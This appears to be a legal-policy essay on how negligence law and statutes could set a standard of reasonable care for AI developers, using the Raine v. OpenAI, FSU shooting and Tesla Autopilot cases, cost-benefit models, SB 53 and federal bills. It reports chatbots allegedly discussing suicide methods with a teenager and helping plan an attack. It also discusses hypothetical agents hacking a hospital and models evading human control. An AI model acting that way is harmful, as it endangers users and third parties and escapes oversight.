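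Plaintiffs usually cite a company's policy to show that the company broke it. Here the parents argue that OpenAI followed a bad policy after abandoning a better one. If a company once used a safeguard, that is strong evidence that the safeguard was feasible. But the old rule may have been narrower than the parents claim. The text they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not obviously include a teenager saying that he feels suicidal.

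OpenAI could also defend the change as a reasonable judgment about how to treat people in crisis, since a flat refusal might leave someone feeling more alone. The Raines cite clinicians who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT immediately tell such users that it is not human and direct them to a person or a crisis line. This recommendation differs from both the old refusal and the long conversations Adam had. A jury might well conclude that careful developers could disagree about when to end a conversation, but that none would let its model discuss suicide methods with a child who had described earlier attempts.

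The parents' emphasis on the old rule complicates their argument for longer testing. They call OpenAI's explanation about long conversations a distraction, because ChatGPT often gave no warning even at the start of an exchange. If that is right, longer testing matters less. They can offer the old rule and longer testing as alternative precautions, but their experts will have to explain which one would probably have saved Adam.

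### OpenAI's defense and the cost of human review

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It denied causing Adam's death, pointed to risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT, and said the model had directed him to help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had misused the service, because its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm.

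The more than 100 referrals support both sides, because they show that a safeguard was working at least some of the time, but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. The terms of use are a weak precaution if OpenAI could expect teenagers to ignore them.

OpenAI promised further changes after the suit, including stronger safeguards in long conversations, according to Fortune (2025). California's rule against using later safety measures to prove negligence does not apply to strict liability. The jury could therefore hear about the new parental controls when deciding the strict product liability claims, but the judge would have to tell jurors not to treat them as proof of negligence.

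A rough cost-benefit analysis of having people review conversations like Adam's is possible, though neither side has published one. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 2,500 full-time staff. If those staff cost $200 million a year and a life is valued at $9.1 million, a figure American regulators have used, the reviews would need to save 22 lives a year to justify their cost. Altman has guessed that 1,500 people a week probably talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then die by suicide. That is 78,000 people a year, so reviewers would need to save about one in 3,500 of them.

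The Hand formula is harder to apply here than it looks, because Altman's figure is a guess about how many of these people die, not how many a reviewer could save. A reviewer sees text from a stranger who may be in another country. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert, also warned in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* that human moderation would make people worry about their privacy. If some users then stopped confiding in anyone, the reviews could do more harm than good. Alerting the parents of known minors would affect far fewer people and is probably easier to defend.

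### The related suits

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of *Raine* with 11 other California cases, so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The petition for coordination covered eight cases. Of those eight, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five involve deaths, two involve minors, and four include claims of negligence per se.

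Negligence per se lets a plaintiff establish breach by showing that the defendant violated a safety statute meant to prevent that kind of harm. The petition cites California's laws against involuntary manslaughter and helping someone commit suicide. If this argument succeeded, the plaintiffs could avoid much of the dispute about safeguards. The argument would be difficult to win, though, because legislators wrote those laws for people, and assisting a suicide requires a deliberate act. In California, a violation also creates only a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

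The litigation is growing quickly. By July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now manages the cases, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the families, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. None of these steps decided anything about reasonable care.

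### What to do about a dangerous user

Some plaintiffs are suing because a user hurt someone else, as the customer did in the hospital example. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. A survivor has filed a similar federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

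OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of these claims. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In response to a separate defense, the widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

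OpenAI had the gunman's messages on its servers, but that does not prove it knew what they said. The plaintiffs would have to show that a careful developer would have used software to scan such conversations for signs of violence, and that these messages would have stood out before the shooting. They may seem more alarming now to readers who know what happened.

The duty argument may be harder for the plaintiffs. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist in that position must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A Florida appeal court declined to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence. ChatGPT's relationship with its users is also much less like a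 therapist's relationship with a patient than some users may believe.

A developer could refuse a suspicious request, have a person review the account, suspend it or call the police. These precautions impose very different burdens. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom will carry out an attack this year. Its monitor flags nine of the ten, along with 0.01% of everyone else, or about 10,000 harmless people. A few employees could review all the flagged accounts. Calling the police about all of them would mean investigating more than 1,100 innocent people for each attacker flagged. The plaintiffs therefore have a better argument that OpenAI should have refused or reviewed the requests than that it should have reported everyone its software flagged.

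Human reviewers make mistakes too. Edelson PC (2026), the Raines' law firm, says a human reviewer restored a user's account after a concern about weapons. If that is accurate, the company already had human review, and the dispute would be about whether its employee did the review carefully.

In a federal case in California over a murder-suicide, OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to wait for the coordinated state cases. The Daily Journal reported that he refused, partly because the risks a developer knows about may differ for self-harm and for harm to others. The shooting in Florida came six days after Adam Raine's death and four months before his parents sued, so their lawsuit could not have warned OpenAI before the shooting.

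State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued on June 1, 2026, and its attorney general wants to hold Altman personally liable. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14, and many of their claims resemble those Meta had recently settled (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These cases could cost OpenAI far more than any one family's suit, but a state enforcing a consumer protection law does not usually have to prove negligence.

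### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla has lost a jury trial over software that shared control with a driver. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through the Florida Keys on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

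The jury considered strict products liability claims that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. The plaintiffs still had to explain what Tesla should have done differently. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers use it elsewhere, and that it did too little to make sure drivers were watching the road. In 2017, two years before the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The plaintiffs could therefore point to a specific precaution and show that Tesla had notice of the need for it.

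Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator, and argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also relied on SAE J3016, the engineering society's standard on levels of automation, under which a driver using Autopilot must supervise constantly. The standard supported Tesla's position that the driver was responsible for watching the road, but it does not specify how a manufacturer should deal with drivers who predictably stop watching.

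In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla. The company owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese article based on Electrek's reporting. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the jurors evidently thought Tesla's conduct was much worse than an ordinary mistake. The compensation did not depend on a finding of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

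The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn it or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. Based on the $43 million figure, the limit would be about $129 million. If the court ruled only on the limit, its decision would not address which safeguards Tesla should have installed.

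Tesla has since settled other cases before juries could hear them, so *Benavides* still reflects only one jury's view of a single crash. One of the settled cases concerned a driver who died in 2023 when his car, with Autopilot on, hit a parked fire truck (IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026)).

The plaintiffs' main precaution, restricting Autopilot to controlled-access roads, would carry over to some AI agents. It is much like limiting which outside systems a coding agent can reach. It would be harder to apply to chatbots, because a developer can't look up which conversations will become dangerous the way a car maker can look up which roads have controlled access.

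### The Los Angeles social media verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided a negligence case against Meta and YouTube. The plaintiff was a young woman who had used their services since childhood and blamed their addictive design for damaging her mental health. In 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected product liability claims in the coordinated California litigation but allowed negligence claims. Jurors therefore had to decide whether each company was negligent in designing or operating its service, whether it negligently failed to warn of the danger, and whether its negligence was a substantial factor in her harm.

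The jury found against Meta and Google and awarded $6 million. Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and both companies had appealed by mid-July (NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)).

The verdict is consistent with *The T.J. Hooper*, because the jury found the defendants negligent even though automatic playback and endless feeds are common across the industry. But like other general verdicts on negligence, it does not identify which feature either company should have changed.

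A day earlier, New Mexico won a $375 million verdict against Meta under the state's consumer protection law. That jury decided whether Meta had broken the statute, not whether it had taken reasonable care. News reports often pair the two verdicts, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) does.

### Which methods the courts have used

Judges in the AI cases have mostly focused on foreseeability, as Conway did when she found a duty in *Garcia*. The plaintiffs' lawyers have concentrated on precautions the defendants did not take. To show that these precautions were feasible, they have relied less on what rival companies do than on what the defendant could already do or used to do. For example, the Raines compare ChatGPT's handling of suicide with its handling of copyrighted books, and OpenAI's 2024 instructions with its 2022 instructions.

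This means the Raines don't need to subpoena five other companies, and OpenAI can hardly argue that its own software was beyond its abilities. But if the Raines win because OpenAI dropped a safeguard, a developer that never had one will learn little about whether it needs one.

The other methods have played almost no part in the reported rulings. No judge in these cases has weighed a safeguard's cost against the risk using actual figures, held chatbot developers to a malpractice standard, or adopted the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes. No court has yet defined reasonable care for a frontier developer. The Los Angeles jury applied the ordinary test of reasonable care, but to social media, and the *Benavides* jury considered a product-defect claim about a Tesla car, not a general-purpose AI model.

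The coordinated cases in San Francisco could be the first to do so. OpenAI can ask Schulman to rule before trial that no reasonable jury could find a breach, and he would then have to consider whether the evidence for each safeguard is strong enough. His ruling would not bind other courts, and a jury might not give reasons for its verdict. Other developers would learn more if an appeal court explained why the evidence about a particular safeguard was or wasn't enough, but such a ruling is probably years away.

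## How an uncertain standard affects developers, and statutes that fix it

A developer has to decide how much to spend on safeguards long before any appeal court explains what reasonable care required. It must guess what a future jury will consider reasonable, and the uncertainty can lead it to take more or less care than it should.

### Too much care or too little

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out when an uncertain standard leads companies to take too little care and when it leads them to take too much. In their basic model, a company cares only about its expected profit. It pays for all the harm if a court finds its conduct too risky, and nothing otherwise. A company that knows the standard will comply exactly, provided the standard is at the right level. If the standard is uncertain, the company might get away with risky conduct,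 so it has less reason to be careful. But each extra precaution also improves its chance of paying nothing, so it may take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

Suppose the developer of the coding agent can choose a light, middle or heavy package of safeguards. The middle package is best for society because it has the lowest total of safeguard costs and remaining harm.

| | Light | Middle | Heavy |
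|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of safeguards | $500,000 | $800,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Expected harm that remains | $1,200,000 | $800,000 | $600,000 |
| Total cost to society | $1,700,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Developer's cost if the law clearly requires the middle package | $1,700,000 | $800,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Developer's cost if its chance of losing in court is 90%, 50% or 10% | $1,580,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,160,000 |
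| Developer's cost if its chance of losing in court is 55%, 50% or 45% | $1,160,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,370,000 |

In the fifth row, the verdict depends heavily on how careful the developer was. The heavy package costs $300,000 more than the middle one and prevents only $200,000 of harm, but it cuts the developer's expected damages by $340,000, so the developer takes too much care. In the last row, the verdict hardly depends on the developer's choice. The light package saves $300,000 and adds only $260,000 to expected damages, so the developer takes too little care. The courts' errors distort the developer's choice in both rows even though they favor neither side, since a developer with the middle package has an even chance of winning.

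Let L be the expected harm and F the chance that the developer loses in court, and let L′ and F′ be the rates at which each rises as the developer takes more risk. At the level of risk that is best for society, the developer gains by taking slightly more if (1 − F) × L′ is greater than F′ × L. The first term is the extra harm it expects not to pay for, and the second is the increase in its expected liability because it is more likely to lose and have to pay for all the harm.

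Raising damages helps in only one of these cases. If courts doubled them, the developer in the last row would switch to the middle package, which is the right result, but the developer in the fifth row would have an even stronger reason to choose the heavy one. A legislature would have to know which row developers are in before using larger awards to correct their incentives.

The second effect disappears if a careless company pays only for the harm that careful conduct would have avoided. Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty can then lead only to too little care. AI cases may move toward this rule as logs improve. If an expert can show that an attack would have got past even the required classifier, the developer owes nothing for that attack.

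The model assumes that companies know their odds of losing, but AI developers don't. For a disputed safeguard such as the classifier, developers are probably closer to the last row, because two juries could disagree about the same evidence and neither would explain why. A limit on which outside systems an agent can reach is closer to the fifth row, since a jury can easily understand it and may punish a company that left it out. Hindsight bias raises the chance of losing in every column. If it raised every chance to 100%, the developer would face strict liability in practice and would choose the middle package.

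### The penalty on new safeguards

A new safeguard can also be legally riskier than an old one that works less well. Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argue that when courts measure care by custom, they in effect tax innovators and subsidize companies that copy conventional technology.

Suppose the customary classifier leaves $800,000 of expected harm, and a developer using it has a 10% chance of losing in court. Its expected damages are $80,000. A new monitoring system costs the same and leaves only $400,000 of expected harm, but jurors have never heard of it, so the developer's chance of losing is 50% and its expected damages are $200,000. Switching to the new system would halve the expected harm but raise the developer's expected damages by $120,000. The developer could run both systems until it had enough evidence to rely on the new one alone, but it would have to pay for both in the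 meantime.

This penalty should be smaller under ordinary negligence than under a malpractice standard, because custom is only evidence in an ordinary negligence case and the developer can show the jury its own tests of the new system. Reliance on custom could also slow safety research even when every company means well, because the first company to abandon a familiar safeguard takes the legal risk and the others can wait for the result.

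### Reasons not to investigate

Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. A company that tests its model thoroughly can cite the testing as proof of care. But the test records can also help a plaintiff show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages.

Makers of other products have similar incentives, but regulators can often require them to test or report hazards. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, even though society depends on a few companies to find out what their models might do. Some of the worst dangers, such as models that evade human control, are among the least understood.

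Strict liability would not solve the problem. Evidence of misconduct would still increase damages, and evidence that the model caused the harm would cost the developer even more, because the plaintiff would no longer have to prove fault. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If an attacker uses a published copy, the company has no log showing which model was used, and the victim may be unable to prove causation. Publishing the weights is the riskier form of release, yet it gives the company some legal protection. Under negligence, the company must weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release careless, a deterrent that strict liability lacks.

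Failing to investigate can itself be negligent, because courts can hold a developer to what reasonable testing would have revealed. This rule works well against a company that released a powerful agent without testing it for hacking, but less well when the danger is subtle, because the plaintiff has to identify the missing test and prove what it would have found. A company that ran the test and ignored the result has created that evidence itself, and jurors will probably judge it more harshly than one that never tested.

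A company therefore has the strongest incentive not to investigate when it expects that it could not afford to act on what it finds. It has much less reason to run a test that might force it to withdraw its best-selling model than one that leads to a $20,000 fix. Companies do sometimes investigate anyway, as Anthropic did in July 2026, though only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident.

### A loss larger than the company

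Liability also deters less when the possible harm is much larger than the company's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. It can lose no more than its $5 billion in a disaster, so under strict liability its expected costs are as follows.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost |
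|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime would be best for society, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. But the developer stops at the basic regime, because moving to the advanced one would cost it another $40 million and save it only $25 million.

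Negligence can reward the developer for adopting the advanced regime, because a jury may then find the developer not liable. If the developer would certainly be liable with the basic regime and certainly not liable with the advanced one, its total cost is $50 million with the advanced regime and $60 million with the basic one. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could then tell its leadership that better safeguards offer some protection from bankruptcy, which they could not argue under strict liability.

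He says that negligence encourages the developer to adopt the comprehensive regime too, but his figures do not support this. Even a developer with no safeguards has an expected loss of only $100 million, so no verdict could make it worth spending $200 million. If juries would excuse the basic regime more than a fifth of the time, the developer would also do better to stop there than to adopt the advanced regime, even if the advanced regime guaranteed that it would win. An uncertain standard therefore weakens the main advantage of negligence in these cases.

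A developer that has already caused a ruinous harm may behave even worse, because until the court enters judgment it has a reason to take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this "gambling for resurrection."

He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for and disclose the harm they cause, or that don't hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, they could also penalize a developer that had left out a specific precaution used by at least one comparable company, if that precaution could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. This would reverse the penalty on new safeguards, because comparable developers would have to adopt them too. It could also force every developer to copy a safeguard that does not work.

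Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, with independent bodies checking their work.

### How a statute can set the standard

A legislature can decide in advance some or all of what counts as reasonable care. The main approaches differ most in what happens when a practice the legislature approved proves inadequate.

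| Type of rule | Effect on the hospital's claim | If the approved practice proves inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence per se | Violating the statute establishes breach | The hospital can still argue that a careful developer would have done more than the statute required |
| Presumption of due care | The jury assumes that a developer that complied was careful | The hospital can try to rebut the presumption |
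| Safe harbor | Compliance defeats the claims the safe harbor covers | The hospital bears its own loss unless an exception applies |
| Stated duty of care | The developer must take reasonable care, but the jury still decides what that means | The jury can find a breach, because the statute approved no particular practice |

Negligence per se would help the hospital most if a statute required coding agents to screen for hacking requests. The hospital would have to prove that the developer did not screen and that screening would have stopped the attack, but not that screening was worth its cost. The statute must also be meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case from 1874, a shipowner broke a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and the plaintiff's sheep washed overboard. The plaintiff lost because the rule was meant to prevent disease.

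Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product complies with mandatory federal safety standards. The plaintiff can rebut this presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. For AI, the first exception would reopen the dispute between experts, though the plaintiff would have to win it. The second would give developers a reason to tell regulators what they found.

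A safe harbor gives developers the most certainty but victims the least protection. For nearly three decades, Michigan law shielded the makers of federally approved drugs. When Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, that law hindered Michigan patients who wanted to sue. The legislature repealed it in 2023, too late to help them. AI safeguards change far faster than painkillers, so an AI safe harbor could become outdated within months.

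### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harms," such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

The bill also listed evidence for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of this evidence was conclusive, so a developer whose protocol matched its rivals' could still have been in breach if all the protocols were poor, much as in *The T.J. Hooper*. The last item would have given developers a reason to investigate risks, which partly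 addresses Ramakrishnan's concern. But the bill did not assign weights to these factors, so a developer would still have had to guess how a court would treat a strong protocol that missed one danger. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It sets no general duty of reasonable care. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. As Ramakrishnan notes, both statutes require developers to disclose their precautions against misuse of models that could carry out major cyberattacks. Both also cover models that, on their own initiative, do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

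These laws make it easier to find out what a developer promised, but they leave the choice of safeguards largely to the developer. A developer whose framework omits a necessary safeguard can comply fully with these laws and still be negligent.

If the developer broke its framework, the hospital could try to use negligence per se. State attorneys general enforce these statutes, but private plaintiffs can sometimes rely on a safety statute in a negligence case even if it gives them no right to sue. It would be harder to show that the statute was meant to prevent this kind of harm. SB 53 is about incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The developer could compare a $40 million break-in to the loss of the sheep in *Gorris*, which the statute in that case was not meant to prevent. The hospital could answer that the same precaution protects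 against large and small attacks, but a judge might well decide that the legislature was concerned only with large ones.

### Certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposed letting developers volunteer for oversight by government-authorized private bodies. If a body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort liability for its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies could compete, using different technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

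Private bodies might update their requirements faster than a legislature could. Ball would also have them oversee the whole company rather than one model, since developers change their models constantly. Oversight could cover matters such as resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring for illicit requests, and giving models to the government for testing before release. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient body. Ball's plan includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom and has the government supervise the bodies.

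The plan would treat the two versions of the hospital's case differently. If a customer used a certified developer's agent to attack the hospital, the safe harbor would apply, and the hospital would have to seek damages from the attacker, who may be anonymous or penniless. If the certified practice turned out to be inadequate, the body could raise its requirements, but this hospital would still bear the loss. If the agent attacked on its own initiative, the hospital could still sue the developer, because nobody had misused the agent.

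Because the plan is voluntary, the private bodies can require only safeguards that cost a developer no more than the protection from liability is worth to it. In the example with three packages of safeguards, a developer facing an uncertain standard expects to spend at least $1.16 million. It would accept a safe harbor that required the $1.1 million heavy package, but not one that required $1.3 million of safeguards. The developer with $5 billion in assets would never volunteer for the $200 million regime, because avoiding liability is worth much less than that to it. Voluntary certification could settle the standard for ordinary misuse, but a legislature that wants expensive safeguards against catastrophe would have to make certification compulsory.

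### The proposals in Congress

The Trump administration has favored lawsuits over new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that developers should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Existing law may not make them liable, because the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own.

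Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It also covers companies that operate AI agents, and provides for both criminal and civil liability (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would help the hospital establish a duty, but the two sides would still argue about whether a reasonable limit had to include a classifier. Because the bill requires "reasonable" limits, a court could also find the whole industry's limits inadequate.

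Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would avoid that argument. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc describes it as holding developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. A developer that followed the best available practice would still pay if that practice failed. That would solve the hospital's problem for a $40 million break-in, but for a $200 billion disaster it would create the same weak incentives as in the insolvency example.

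Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a federal duty of care. Companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable steps. The senators had published no text by mid-September. A power to block releases could prevent harms too large for any company to pay for, while a duty enforced only after an accident could not reliably prevent them. The wording would determine whether a victim could sue if the government failed to block a dangerous model.

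The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on November 19, would require safety frameworks and incident reports, allow civil penalties, and give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling," so states could require more if the federal rules proved too weak. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

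### When federal law displaces state negligence law

Congress can override state negligence law through preemption, which can turn a federal minimum into a complete defense. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a detailed review, and a federal statute barred states from adding different safety requirements. The US Supreme Court treated a negligence verdict as one of those requirements, so the patient's claim failed. If Congress used similar words for AI models that an agency had approved, a victim could lose even after proving that the approved safeguards were inadequate.

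Federal law can bar a state lawsuit even when the federal statute has a clause preserving such suits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The federal statute said that complying with its standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still barred her claim, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. An AI developer could make the same argument if a federal agency had deliberately let companies choose between a classifier and monitoring.

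The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, while the SAFE AI Act would leave states free to go further. A House draft from June 2026 would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Ordinary negligence law seems more likely to survive because it applies to everyone rather than targeting AI, but a developer could argue that a verdict faulting its safety training has the same effect as a law targeting AI development. Congress could prevent years of litigation by saying expressly whether injured people may still sue.

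The American Law Institute's planned principles on AI liability may also guide courts. The principles will not bind judges, who can adopt the parts they find persuasive, as they have often done with the institute's Restatements. Developers will therefore have less certainty than under a safe harbor. But if a recommended rule turns out badly, the next court can decline to follow it without waiting for a legislature.
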